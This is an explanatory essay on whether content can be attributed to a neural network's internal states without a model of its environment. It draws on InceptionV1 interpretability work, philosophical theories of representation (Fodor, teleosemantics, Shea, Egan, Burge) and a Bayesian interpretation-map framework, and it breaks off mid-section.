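# Can content be attributed to an AI system's internal states without a model of its environment?

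## What does it mean for an internal state to represent something?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its inner workings. Researchers in this field often claim that part of a network represents something outside it, such as a dog, a square on a game board, or the truth of a sentence. Philosophers have long argued about what makes an internal state represent something in people and animals, and researchers who hope to detect an AI system's lies from its internal activity now face the same question.

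InceptionV1 is an image classifier, a network that receives a photograph and returns a label such as "beagle". One of its units, 4b:409, becomes active for photographs of dogs' heads. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, asked how anyone could know that this unit is a dog head detector. It might instead detect snouts, a type of fur that grows only on heads, or, at a lower level, a certain arrangement of light and dark pixels.

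The network computes in layers. A picture enters as a grid of numbers, and each unit in the first layer multiplies some of these numbers by weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. Units in the next layer do the same with the first layer's results, and so on up to the layer that scores the possible labels. The number a unit computes for a given picture is its activation. The activations of a whole layer form a list, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units with weights v = (v₁, …, vₙ), and the sum v₁a₁ + … + vₙaₙ measures how far the point lies along it. A single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

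Training sets the network's weights. Engineers choose an objective, here a score for how well the network's labels match the ones people gave the pictures, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve that score. The objective doesn't specify features such as fur or snouts, so the network can use any property that helps separate the labels. Because the labels include about a hundred kinds of dog, units that respond to dogs help improve the score.

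Olah's evidence about 4b:409 came from photographs that activate it and from feature visualization, a technique that alters an image step by step to maximize the unit's activation. The resulting image combined snout, eyes and fur in one layout, so Olah settled on "something more like a dog head". This is a fair argument that the unit doesn't represent fur alone or a snout alone. It doesn't rule out that the unit represents the pixel arrangement, because the image that activates it most is not a photograph of a dog, or of anything. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) remark that the visualization of a dog head unit in the same network has a geometry no real animal could have. Either the unit is most active when it misrepresents its input, or it represents something that can be present without a dog.

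### Vehicle and content

Philosophers would distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the internal item that carries the content, such as a unit, a direction, or a pattern of activations. The content is what the vehicle represents, and so it sets the conditions under which the representation is accurate. On a map, the ink is the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. A content attribution is the claim that a given vehicle has a given content. For 4b:409, everyone agrees on the vehicle.

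The literature often confuses internal states with what they represent. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace much of the confusion to the word "feature". Olah and colleagues write that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of things inside a network, but they also write of "dog related features, including heads", which belong to dogs. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay that collects such passages, finds that a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues mostly uses "feature" for things like a dog snout or the colour red, but occasionally for directions in activation space. Even people who use the word only for things inside the network disagree about which things it covers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and components of circuits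 (small subnetworks that do a particular job) as things called features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, calls the notion "central yet elusive". It is safest to use "feature" for the unit or direction and "property" for what belongs to the dog.

It is important to distinguish a vehicle from its content because finding the vehicle is a separate research problem, and solving it doesn't determine the content. InceptionV1 has a unit, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It also has a fairly clean car detector, but the next layer spreads that detector's information over several units that mostly respond to dogs. Sorting this out is hard, which is why researchers turned from single units to directions. But someone who has found the right direction may still not know whether it stands for dogs or for fluffy-looking things.

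### Environment, observation and data

The candidates for the content of 4b:409 belong to different domains. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn…*, distinguish the world, the process of observation and the data, using a network that classifies handwritten digits as their example. The world contains people with pens, each trying to draw a digit. Observation is everything that turns the drawings into files, including cameras and digitization. The data are the 784 numbers the network receives for each image, one for each cell of a 28 by 28 grid.

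For the dog unit, the environment is the dogs, their owners, the furniture and anything else photographed. Observation includes the camera and photographers' habits, such as favoring faces and seldom photographing a dog from behind. The data are pixel values. "Fur" is ambiguous because it can mean the dog's coat, which is in the environment, or a fine-grained texture in the pixels. The network receives only the data. A photograph of a dog and a photograph of a very good model of a dog could match in every pixel, and then every activation would match too.

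Li and colleagues also describe a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera films a living room while the network drives the motors, so the network's outputs change what the camera films next. An environment in this sense is whatever produces a system's inputs and is affected by its outputs. Probes are simple functions that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. Li and colleagues observe that work with probes doesn't always make clear whether the property belongs to the world or to the data.

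### Determination and discovery

The question of whether one can attribute content without a model of the environment combines two questions. The first, about determination, is whether facts about the environment make the content what it is. For example, if a network with identical weights had come from a world where all those photographs showed lifelike models, would 4b:409 stand for something else? The second, about discovery, is whether an analyst must use some description of the environment to find out what the content is.

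Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes what a state represents (this neuron represents edges) from why it represents that (perhaps because of its causal connections to edges). He notes that the most popular theories make content depend on a system's surroundings. If they are right, an interpreter needs facts about those surroundings as well as the weights and activations. He suggests that interpreters could avoid this requirement by limiting themselves to "narrow" content, which internal states determine by themselves.

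So a yes to the determination question supports a yes to the discovery question, but doesn't guarantee it. People can read a thermometer correctly without knowing how heat drives liquid up a tube, because whoever printed the scale had already accounted for that. Similarly, an analyst who uses an existing dataset's labels can rely on what the people who wrote them knew about dogs.

Even if a system's internal states don't determine their content on their own, it may still be possible to discover that content without a model of the environment. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives a mathematical test for whether a machine's states can be consistently treated as beliefs about some hidden variable. The test uses only how those states change with the inputs, not facts about the actual surroundings. However, every interpretation that passes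 includes a model of the hidden states and of how they produce the inputs. That model "need not match the true environment dynamics". If a system's inferences suit one environment but fail in another, an observer could still treat its states in the second environment as false beliefs.

A "model of the environment" is therefore only the analyst's description of the environment's states and of how they give rise to the inputs. It can be a hypothesis, very partial, or plainly wrong. Nobody could write down the process that produced the handwritten digits, as Li and colleagues point out, but it helps a good deal to know that each person was trying to draw one of ten figures. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, treat the model as something an observer brings to a system, so two observers might attribute different beliefs to the same machine.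 How much a false model matters depends on what fixes the content. If the real environment fixes it, an analyst who is wrong about the environment is liable to be wrong about the content too.

### What a content attribution has to do

Disciplines differ over what counts as a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers, sorts uses of the term by how much they require. The most lenient, common in machine learning, requires only that a state carry information about something, meaning that the two are statistically dependent. By that standard, any hidden layer represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Neuroscientists often add that the information must be in a form the rest of the brain could use, which they test by seeing whether a simple decoder can extract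 it. For example, signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but it becomes easy to extract only after further processing. Philosophers and some neuroscientists require that the state actually affect behaviour.

Baker and colleagues sensibly decline to rank these usages because they serve different kinds of research. But the lenient usage is not enough for attributing content.

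The most serious defect of explaining representation by correlation alone is that it leaves no room for error. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose, as Baker and colleagues do for the sake of argument, that a brain region responds to face-like objects exactly as it does to faces. Going by correlation alone, the region represents "a face or a face-like object", and it is never mistaken. Its response to an outlet counts as a misrepresentation, a state whose content doesn't fit how things are, only if we add that the region's task is to pick out other people. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes the same point about the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information, on which a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. No state can carry false information in that sense, so representing must involve more than carrying information, or be something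 different.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the possibility of misrepresentation. The philosopher Harding proposed in 2023 that a language model should meet three conditions before we say it represents, for instance, grammatical number: its activations bear information about grammatical number, the system uses that information, and the activations could in principle misrepresent it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the third condition redundant for its own purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. Chalmers treats it more as a condition that a theory of content must meet than as a principle that determines content. These disagreements are about what to require before calling something a representation, and none of them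 is a reason to accept an attribution under which 4b:409 could never be wrong about anything.

Anyone attributing content to an internal state also has to choose among properties that occur together. In ordinary photographs, dogs' heads appear with snouts, fur and certain pixel patterns, so a unit that correlates with one correlates with all of them. The same problem arises in neuroscience. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and Baker and colleagues note that such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of surface texture. Olah and colleagues complain that people lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and an object detector.

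Experiments can separate some of these properties, with effort. Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and found that image classifiers mostly went by texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the supposed texture also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that it filled the background as well as the object. They instead suppressed one cue at a time. A standard classifier, ResNet50, kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. Human participants kept 76% with the shuffled patches. So such networks probably don't rely mainly on textures such as fur. However, the comparison is a little uneven, because on the team's own measures the filter left about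 half of the texture, while the shuffling removed more than four fifths of the shape. The experiment also tested whole networks, not individual units.

Even a perfect version of the experiment would raise the problem of error again. Suppose it showed that 4b:409 responds to anything shaped like a dog's head, including toys. One analyst could conclude that the unit represents dog-head shapes, and another that it represents dogs' heads and misrepresents toys as dogs' heads. The results fit both conclusions, which philosophers call underdetermination.

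Finally, the attribution should help explain what the system does. If nothing downstream uses the information a state carries, attributing content to the state explains nothing about the output. Units like 4b:409 seem to meet this condition. Olah reports that when researchers removed a unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network mislabelled animals that faced right. But it's less clear that the explanation needs to mention dogs. One could trace the whole path from picture to label in terms of pixels and weights. That account would omit why the label is so often correct, which is that this arrangement of pixels usually comes from a dog in the photographs people take. A sceptic could accept all of this and still reply that dogs help explain the network's success but the unit represents only pixels.

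## Which facts fix content, according to the main theories?

A frog shoots out its tongue at a passing fly, and also at a black pellet that an experimenter flicks past it, because its visual system reacts to almost anything small, dark and moving. In both cases a signal in the frog's brain triggers the strike. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this signal represents a fly, food, a small dark moving thing, or just a pattern of light on the retina. Whether the frog is mistaken about the pellet depends on the answer. The view that InceptionV1's dog head unit represents only pixels is the same kind of view as the one that the frog's signal represents only the pattern on its retina.

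Six kinds of theory differ on whether content depends on the frog's present surroundings, on its past, or on nothing outside the frog.

### Causes and information

One theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The crudest version, on which a state represents cats only if nothing but cats ever causes it, leaves no room for error. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Because a fox has now caused her state, the state must represent something like "a cat or a small fox", so Joan is right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Correlation had the same difficulty with faces and electrical outlets. The frog could never be wrong either, because its signal would represent "a fly or a pellet or anything else that sets it off".

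In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske defined information strictly, so that a state R carries the information that C if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. To allow for error, he proposed that a state acquires its content during a period of learning, when a teacher makes sure that only the right things trigger it, and that it is in error if something else triggers it later.

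Fodor objected that the learning period doesn't exclude the wrong causes. If a small fox had turned up during Joan's lessons, it would have triggered the same state that cats did, but the lessons happened to include no foxes. Similarly, leaving toy dogs out of an image classifier's training photographs doesn't by itself make a unit represent dogs rather than "dogs or toy dogs".

Fodor's own answer, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), was that the wrong causes depend on the right ones, but not the other way round. Foxes trigger Joan's state only because cats do and foxes look like cats. If cats lost their power to trigger it, foxes would too. But if Joan learned to recognize foxes, cats would still trigger it. This asymmetric dependence makes the content "cat". The theory needs facts about how things in the environment would affect the state if circumstances changed, but not about the state's history.

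The frog is a harder case for Fodor. If flies turned white, they would stop triggering the signal, while black pellets would still trigger it. If small dark things lost their power to trigger it, flies would lose theirs too. So flies trigger the signal only because small dark things do, which means that the signal represents a small, dark, moving thing and the frog is right about the pellet. However, the same reasoning also applies to the frog's retina. Small dark things trigger the signal only because they produce a certain retinal pattern, which suggests that the signal represents that pattern. Fodor could reply that people recognize a cat by sight, by sound and by inference, so the thought of a cat doesn't depend on a fixed list of sensory patterns. That is plausible for people, but it helps less with a frog that has one fixed way of detecting flies, or with a network that receives only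 pixels.

### Functions

Teleosemantics is the view that a state's content depends on its function, which is what natural selection, learning or a designer produced it to do. Most of its defenders understand functions historically. The function of hearts is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. A damaged heart still has this function even if it can't pump. Because things can fail to perform their functions, functions seem to offer a way to explain error.

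Theories that appeal to function don't always settle whether a state represents something nearby or something more distant. Dretske, who adopted a theory of this kind in 1986, discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north and so down into mud that contains little oxygen, which suits them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. One could say that the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free mud, and that the bar magnet makes them misrepresent where it is, or that their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, which they still do perfectly. Selection favoured the magnets for indicating both, because they track the mud by tracking the field.

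In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) explains a state's content by what the state leads to instead of what triggers it. Suppose a state R prompts behaviour B, and the mechanism behind B has the function of achieving some end E. Then R represents the condition C under which B will achieve E. For example, vervet monkeys look up when they hear a certain alarm call. Looking up protects them if an eagle is overhead, so the call means "eagle", even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. The disjunction problem doesn't arise, because the causes of the call play no part in fixing its content.

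The frog's strike succeeds when there is an insect to catch, so on this account the signal represents a flying insect and the frog is wrong about the pellet. But catching an insect is useful only if the frog then swallows and digests it, so one could also say that the signal represents a stomach filler or a source of nutrients. Papineau answers that each part of an animal has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is responsible for. If the frog catches an insect and can't digest it, the stomach has failed, not the mechanism that aims the tongue.

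Other teleosemanticists disagree. Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first theories of this kind in 1984, also looks at the mechanisms that use a representation. The frog's prey-catching system spread because it fed frogs, which it did only when the signal coincided with food. So for Millikan the signal represents frog food. Karen Neander looked at the mechanisms that produce the signal. Selection can favour a visual system for responding to a property only if the system can respond to that property, and frogs can't see nutritional value. So for Neander the signal represents something small, dark and moving, and the frog is right about the pellet. Frogs can still make mistakes on her account, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a relay station in the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

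Neander also gave a reason why the content is the small dark thing rather than the light reaching the frog's retina. The frog's visual system responds to small dark things by responding to the light they reflect, not the other way round. Selection favoured the response to light as a means of responding to the things. Critics have questioned whether this addition fits the rest of the theory.

A story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski illustrates the disagreement. A mutation gives creatures called kimu a brain state that responds to red, along with a liking for red. Each dawn they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. The mutation spreads only because it protects them from the snorf, so on Millikan's theory the state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski found that absurd, since the kimu might be unable to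 recognize a snorf and would walk up to a red flag surrounded by snorf. Papineau replies that we find it absurd because we imagine the kimu using their colour vision for many purposes. If they did, redness might well be the condition that made all those behaviours succeed. But if the state only ever makes them climb a hill, it is less clear that "no snorf here" is wrong.

Millikan and Neander could agree about every fly a frog ever caught and still attribute different contents to the signal. Even a complete and accurate history of the environment would therefore not be enough to determine the signal's content unless the analyst had also decided how history fixes content.

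Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, extends teleosemantics in a way that matters for trained systems. He defines a task function as an outcome that meets two conditions. First, the system can produce the outcome robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Second, either a designer intended the system to produce it, or producing it has contributed to evolutionary success, to the survival of the individual organism, or, through learning, to the system's tendency to produce it again.

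Learning from feedback can create a task function quickly. If a parent smiles when a child claps, and the smiles teach the child when to clap, then clapping acquires the function of making the parent smile, whether or not evolution played a part. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain acquires a function that doesn't help it survive or reproduce. Shea restricts only his condition about survival to organisms, so a neural network that learns from feedback could have task functions without having evolved, provided its outcomes are robust.

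For a task function to fix content, the system must also contain states whose relations to the environment help explain how it performs the task. One such relation is correlation, but most states correlate with many things. According to Shea, a state's content comes from the correlations that most directly explain the system's success. The frog's signal correlates with a pattern on the retina and with a fly at a certain place. The retinal pattern helps explain how the frog catches flies only because it correlates with flies, so the fly is the better candidate for what the signal represents. This holds even though frogs can't tell flies from other small dark things, because Shea doesn't require a state to represent whatever it correlates with most strongly.

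Shea admits that some indeterminacy remains. "Fly" and "flying nutritious object" explain the frog's success equally well, so he says only that the signal represents something "flyish" at a particular location. This seems reasonable for a frog. When someone labels a unit with an English word, the word may likewise be more precise than the unit's content.

### Structure and role

Robert Cummins's *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) bases content on structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. A street map represents a city because the lines on it stand in the same spatial relations as the streets. Cummins distinguishes what a representation represents from its target, the thing it is meant to represent on a given occasion. If someone uses a map of Lyon to find their way around Marseille, the map still represents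 Lyon accurately, and the error comes from applying it to the wrong target.

On this view, a structure doesn't need the environment to have content, but something has to determine its target. The frog's signals have some structure, because different signals send the tongue in different directions, and the relations among the signals mirror the relations among places in front of the frog. But the mapping is the same whether the thing at a given place is a fly or a pellet, so it doesn't determine which one the signal represents. Max Newman's objection that such mappings are too easy to find and Shea's requirement that a system exploit them both bear on whether structure could fix content more precisely in richer systems.

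Functional role theories identify a state's content with its causal role, which includes what tends to produce it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. Ned Block defended a version in 1986. If the role includes only causes and effects up to the surface of the body, facts about the environment don't help fix the content. This is one way to understand the "narrow" content that Chalmers recommends to interpreters.

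Narrow content became important because of a thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but a different compound, which he called XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. An Earth dweller and his double on Twin Earth could match in every relevant internal respect, yet one would use "water" to refer to H₂O and the other to XYZ. Putnam concluded that what is in a speaker's head doesn't fix what their words refer to. In 1979 Tyler Burge extended the argument to thoughts and to the social environment. A man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh has a false belief, because doctors use "arthritis" only for joints. If his community had used the word more broadly, the same internal states would have given him a different belief, which could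 have been true.

Twin Earth is a strong argument that reference depends on the environment, but it doesn't show that every kind of content does. Block replied by dividing content into two factors, a narrow role that the doubles share and a reference that they don't. The narrow factor explains why both doubles reach for a glass when they are thirsty. Fodor, in 1987, treated narrow content as a function from environments to ordinary contents, which returns H₂O for a thinker on Earth and XYZ for the same thinker on Twin Earth. An analyst who knows only the function can't tell whether a given thought is true until they supply an environment.

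The frog's signal has the same role whether a fly or a pellet triggers it. Its narrow content can therefore be no more specific than "the sort of thing that looks like this and calls for a strike", so the signal is accurate in both cases.

### Interpretation and gloss

Interpretationists start from the whole system rather than a single state, and hold that it has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Donald Davidson argued that someone interpreting a speaker of an entirely unknown language must assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about their surroundings. David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked which constraints would then determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Daniel Dennett held that having beliefs means behaving in a way that an observer can reliably predict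 by treating the system as rational, given its needs and situation.

These theories depend on the environment because behaviour makes sense only in a setting. Dennett's example is the coin detector in a drinks machine. It enters a state, Q, when someone inserts either an American quarter or a Panamanian quarter-balboa, which has the same size and weight. In the United States, entering Q for a quarter-balboa is an error. If the owner moves the machine to Panama to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, the same response becomes correct, although the device hasn't changed. Dennett denied that there is any deeper fact about what Q really represents.

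He was equally relaxed about the frog. "Fly", "food" and "small dark thing" all help predict when it will strike, and he saw no need for a fact that makes one of them correct. Davidson would probably have refused to interpret the frog, since he doubted that animals without language have beliefs. Interpretationism was developed for creatures with many connected beliefs and desires, so it is little help with a single signal in a frog or a single unit in a network. This leaves open whether the behaviour of a more complex system would narrow down the interpretations.

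Frances Egan argues that the essential job of a scientific theory of an internal mechanism is to specify the mathematical function the mechanism computes, and that the theory doesn't have to give the mechanism's states content about the world. When scientists add that a state represents an edge or a fly, they are adding a gloss, an informal commentary that connects the mathematics to the animal's success in its usual surroundings. Unlike the function, the gloss depends on the environment, and it also depends on what the scientists want to explain. For the frog, the essential description would be a function from patterns of light to directions of tongue movement. A researcher who studies feeding might gloss the signal as "food", and one who studies vision might prefer "small dark thing". When the pellet triggers the signal, the signal is in error under the first gloss but not under the second.

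| Theory | What fixes content | Environmental facts it needs | The frog's signal | Is the frog wrong about the pellet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal and informational | Causes during learning (Dretske 1981), or the causes on which other causes depend (Fodor) | Past for Dretske, present for Fodor | Small dark moving thing, on Fodor's test | No |
| Teleosemantics | Functions that come from selection, learning or design | Past | Flying insect (Papineau), frog food (Millikan), something "flyish" (Shea), small dark moving thing (Neander) | Yes, except for Neander |
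| Structural correspondence | A match between relations inside and relations outside | None for content, though the target may need some | A place in front of the frog | The mapping doesn't settle it |
| Functional role, narrow version | Causes and effects up to the body's surface | None | Whatever looks like this and calls for a strike | No |
| Interpretationism | The best interpretation of the whole system | Present, and past for Davidson | Several equally good answers, for Dennett | No single answer |
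| Egan's deflationary view | The mathematical function, plus a gloss | None for the function, present for the gloss | A value of the function, glossed to suit the explanation | Depends on the gloss |

The theories also disagree about a network with exactly the same weights as InceptionV1 but trained in a world where all the dog photographs showed lifelike models of dogs. On a narrow functional role theory, unit 4b:409 would have the same content in both worlds. On Shea's theory, it would probably have different content, because correlations with the models rather than real dogs would explain how training shaped the network's success. Egan would say that the unit computes the same function in both worlds but that we have reason to gloss it differently.

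### Swampman

If content depends on history, then something without a history has no content. Davidson illustrated this in 1987 with Swampman, a perfect physical copy of Davidson that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman talks with Davidson's friends, who notice no difference. But he has never learned anything and has no ancestors, so on standard versions of teleosemantics his brain states represent nothing. The difficulty, according to *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, is that Swampman gives thoughtful answers to questions, which looks like a clear case of representing.

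Some teleosemanticists accept the conclusion and say that our intuitions about Swampman are wrong, much as people were once wrong to think that whales were fish. Papineau prefers to say that Swampman is irrelevant. He offers teleosemantics as a discovery about what representation is in the actual world, like the discovery that water is H₂O, and the actual world contains no Swampmen. If one turned up, the theory would be false. This doesn't seem to settle the matter, because an opponent can agree that every real representation has a history and still doubt that the history is what makes it a representation. Papineau also argues that, in practice, nobody could work out how such a system operates without considering what its parts were for. That is a good reason to think that an analyst needs to know the system's history, but it doesn't show that the system's content depends on that history.

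Shea gives a more direct argument for history, using two imaginary swamp systems. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser just as reliably reaches slightly to one side, so that objects bounce off the edge of its hand. A chance alteration then makes Catcher behave exactly like Misser. If all that matters is what a system is now disposed to do, the altered Catcher is succeeding at glancing objects off its hand, not failing to catch them. On that view, no system could reliably make the same error, yet a guided missile that always lands a kilometre north of its target clearly does. Shea concludes that, in simple systems, only history can make some outcomes successes and others failures. Without that distinction, correct and incorrect representation would have nothing to explain.

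Shea also makes the conclusion easier to accept by arguing that a swamp system, which has no content at first, starts to acquire some as soon as feedback shapes its behaviour. After Catcher has practised on a few falling objects, catching them is its task function, and an alteration that made it miss would produce a real error. Shea leaves open whether a swamp human, being conscious and far more complex, would represent things from the start. His argument is convincing for simple systems, but it assumes that successful behaviour must have some connection with what has been good for the system. Someone who sees no need for that assumption can say that Catcher and Misser each have their own standard of success.

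Others have tried to define functions without appealing to history. On Bence Nanay's theory, a state has the function of carrying certain information if carrying it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Timothy Schroeder bases functions on regulation, in which a process corrects departures from a goal, as a thermostat does. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that both theories depend on what a system would do under certain conditions. If these are the actual conditions, states lose their content too easily. An animal's visual states, for example, would lose theirs in complete darkness, because nothing would correct them if they were wrong. If they are standard conditions, something has to determine what is standard, and Hundertmark thinks the most plausible candidate is the history of selection or design.

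The dilemma is a problem for anyone who wants to explain error by function without appealing to history. It doesn't affect narrow content or Egan's mathematical functions, which Swampman would share with Davidson from the moment Swampman appeared.

### The dispute over Marr's theory of vision

The argument about AI systems is a version of one that philosophers had in the 1980s and 1990s about the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of vision. Marr's book *Vision* (1982) describes how a visual system could work out the shapes and positions of objects from the light that reaches the eyes. An early step finds places where brightness changes sharply. The system blurs the image brightness I(x, y) with a bell-shaped filter G and then takes second derivatives, which amounts to computing ∇²G ∗ I. Sharp changes in brightness show up where the result crosses zero. These places often correspond to the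 edges of objects, but a shadow or a painted line can produce them too.

Marr relied on facts about the environment to explain how vision could succeed. To judge depth, for example, the visual system has to match each point in the left eye's image with one in the right eye's, and usually many matches are possible. Marr reduced the number by assuming that a point on a surface is in only one place at a time and that most surfaces are fairly smooth. In a world of swirling dust, the same procedure would often give wrong answers. So Marr used a model of the environment to discover what the visual system does. The philosophers disputed whether the environment also helps make the system's states what they are.

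Egan uses the term "individualism" for the view that content doesn't depend on the environment. In *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, she describes it as the thesis that individuals who are the same in all internal physical respects are the same psychologically.

Burge argued in 1986 that Marr's theory of vision is not individualistic. He imagined a person whose visual system has a state that thin shadows normally cause. Occasionally a thin crack causes it instead, and the person misperceives the crack as a shadow. Then he imagined the same person, physically unchanged, in a world where cracks normally cause the state and no such shadows are visible. In that world, Burge said, the state represents cracks. Since Marr's theory identifies visual states partly by what they represent, it would treat the states in the two cases as different, even though nothing inside the person differs.

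This is a Twin Earth case for vision, and it doesn't rely on language or experts. But the argument works only if the theory would attribute "shadow" to one person and "crack" to the other, which Gabriel Segal denied in 1989. The state responds to both shadows and cracks, and nothing inside the visual system distinguishes them, so Segal proposed that the state represents the same broader category in both people, which he called "crackdow". Marr's theory could then identify states by content and still be individualistic.

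Segal shows that Burge's description isn't the only one that fits the facts. However, his solution brings back the disjunction problem. The person who took a crack for a shadow no longer made an error in early vision, because a crack is a crackdow. If thin hairs caused the state in a third world, the category would presumably have to include hairs as well. Segal can reply that the system still makes errors when no crackdow is there, and that early vision may be this undiscriminating. *Individualism and Marr's Computational Theory of Vision* (1996) also opposes Burge, but with a different argument from Segal's.

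Egan's disagreement with Burge is more fundamental. She accepts that the content of visual states depends on the environment, but denies that a computational theory uses content to identify them. On her view, the early visual mechanism is the mechanism it is because it computes ∇²G ∗ I. If the same mechanism formed part of another creature's hearing, it would compute the same function, but its states would have different content. Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* quotes a 1995 passage in which she says that the role of content is to connect "the formal characterization of an internal process with the subject's environment".

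If Egan is right, Burge's argument doesn't show that the environment determines which computational states a system has. But she agrees with Burge that whether a state represents a crack or a shadow depends on the environment, so on her view an interpreter can't answer that question without considering the environment.

Shagrir agrees with Burge that content affects a system's computational identity, but thinks Burge's reasons are wrong. His argument begins with an electronic device that has two gates, each with two inputs. Voltages can be low (under 2.5 volts), middling (2.5 to 5) or high (over 5). When both inputs are low, both gates give a low output. When one input is low and the other high, the first gate gives a middling output and the second a high one. When both inputs are high, the first gate gives a high output and the second a middling one.

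If we count only high voltages as 1, the outputs for these three cases are 00, 01 and 10. These are 0, 1 and 2 in binary, so the device adds its inputs. But if we count both middling and high voltages as 1, the outputs are 00, 11 and 11, and each gate computes "or", giving 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The same device implements both formal structures at once, and a complete physical description of it wouldn't determine which of them is its computation.

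Shagrir argues that when a device implements more than one formal structure, its task determines which one is relevant. If the device is doing addition, the relevant structure is the one that adds. He thinks the same holds for brains: a theory of vision describes only the structure that underlies the visual task, and what the states represent helps determine which structure that is. So Egan can't treat the formal description as complete before considering content.

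Shagrir's argument is a good one against the idea that a system's computation can simply be read from its physics, but it is less clear how much it helps Burge. Adding is a task with numbers, so mathematical content is enough to choose between the two structures, and Egan already treats mathematical content as essential. Shagrir rejects Burge's claim that specific worldly content, such as being green, is part of a computational description. He also says that his argument works whether or not content depends on the environment. An analyst who accepts the argument has to decide what task a neural network performs before saying what it computes, but needs a further argument to show that facts about the environment settle the task.

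## Can content be read from internal dynamics alone?

Engineers can inspect every weight in a neural network, so they can calculate exactly how its internal state will change in response to any input. They rarely know its environment nearly as well, so it would be convenient if those changes were enough to show what the states represent. Virgo and colleagues tried to establish how much the changes can show about one kind of content, beliefs that take the form of probabilities, with a mathematical test published in 2021. Their interpreter looks at how internal states change, rather than at behaviour as Dennett's does. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), from the same research programme, returns to outward behaviour and ignores the internal states.

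### Machines, models and interpretation maps

In this theory, a machine has a set of possible states, a set of possible inputs and an update rule. The rule gives the probability γ(y′ | y, s) that a machine in state y will move to state y′ when it receives input s. For a deterministic machine, these probabilities are all 0 or 1. A thermostat fits this description, and so does a neural network that reads a text one word at a time.

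The analyst then supplies a hypothesis about where the inputs come from. The hypothesis is a hidden Markov model, a process whose state nobody can observe directly. At each step the process moves from its hidden state h to its next state h′ and emits an observation s, with probabilities κ(h′, s | h) that depend only on h. For example, the hidden state could be the season in a distant country, and the observations the clothes a friend there wears in daily photographs. In a special case the hidden state never changes, like the bias of a coin, and the observations are evidence about what it is.

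An interpretation map connects the machine to the model. It assigns to each machine state y a probability distribution ψ(h | y) over hidden states, which is the belief that the analyst attributes to the machine in that state. The belief and the model together imply a probability for each combination of next hidden state and next input:

P_y(h′, s) = Σ_h ψ(h | y) κ(h′, s | h)

Adding these up over all h′ gives P_y(s), the probability that the machine, on this interpretation, assigns to receiving s next.

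So far the map could be anything. Bayes' rule is what limits it. The rule tells a reasoner how to revise a probability after new evidence: divide the probability of the hypothesis and the evidence together by the probability of the evidence. An interpretation is consistent if the machine's changes of state always match this revision. For a machine with discrete states, the condition is:

if γ(y′ | y, s) > 0, then P_y(h′, s) = P_y(s) · ψ(h′ | y′) for every h′

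If input s can take the machine from state y to state y′, then the belief attributed to y′ must be the result of updating the belief attributed to y on s by Bayes' rule.

This condition depends only on whether the update rule γ is greater than zero, so a transition that happens 99% of the time and one that happens once in a billion times constrain the interpretation equally.

It follows that some machines have only trivial interpretations, in which every state carries the same belief. Suppose that any input can take a machine from any state to any state. Pick a state y and an input s that has nonzero probability under the belief attributed to y. Bayes' rule allows only one belief after s. Since the machine could then be in any state, every state must carry that belief.

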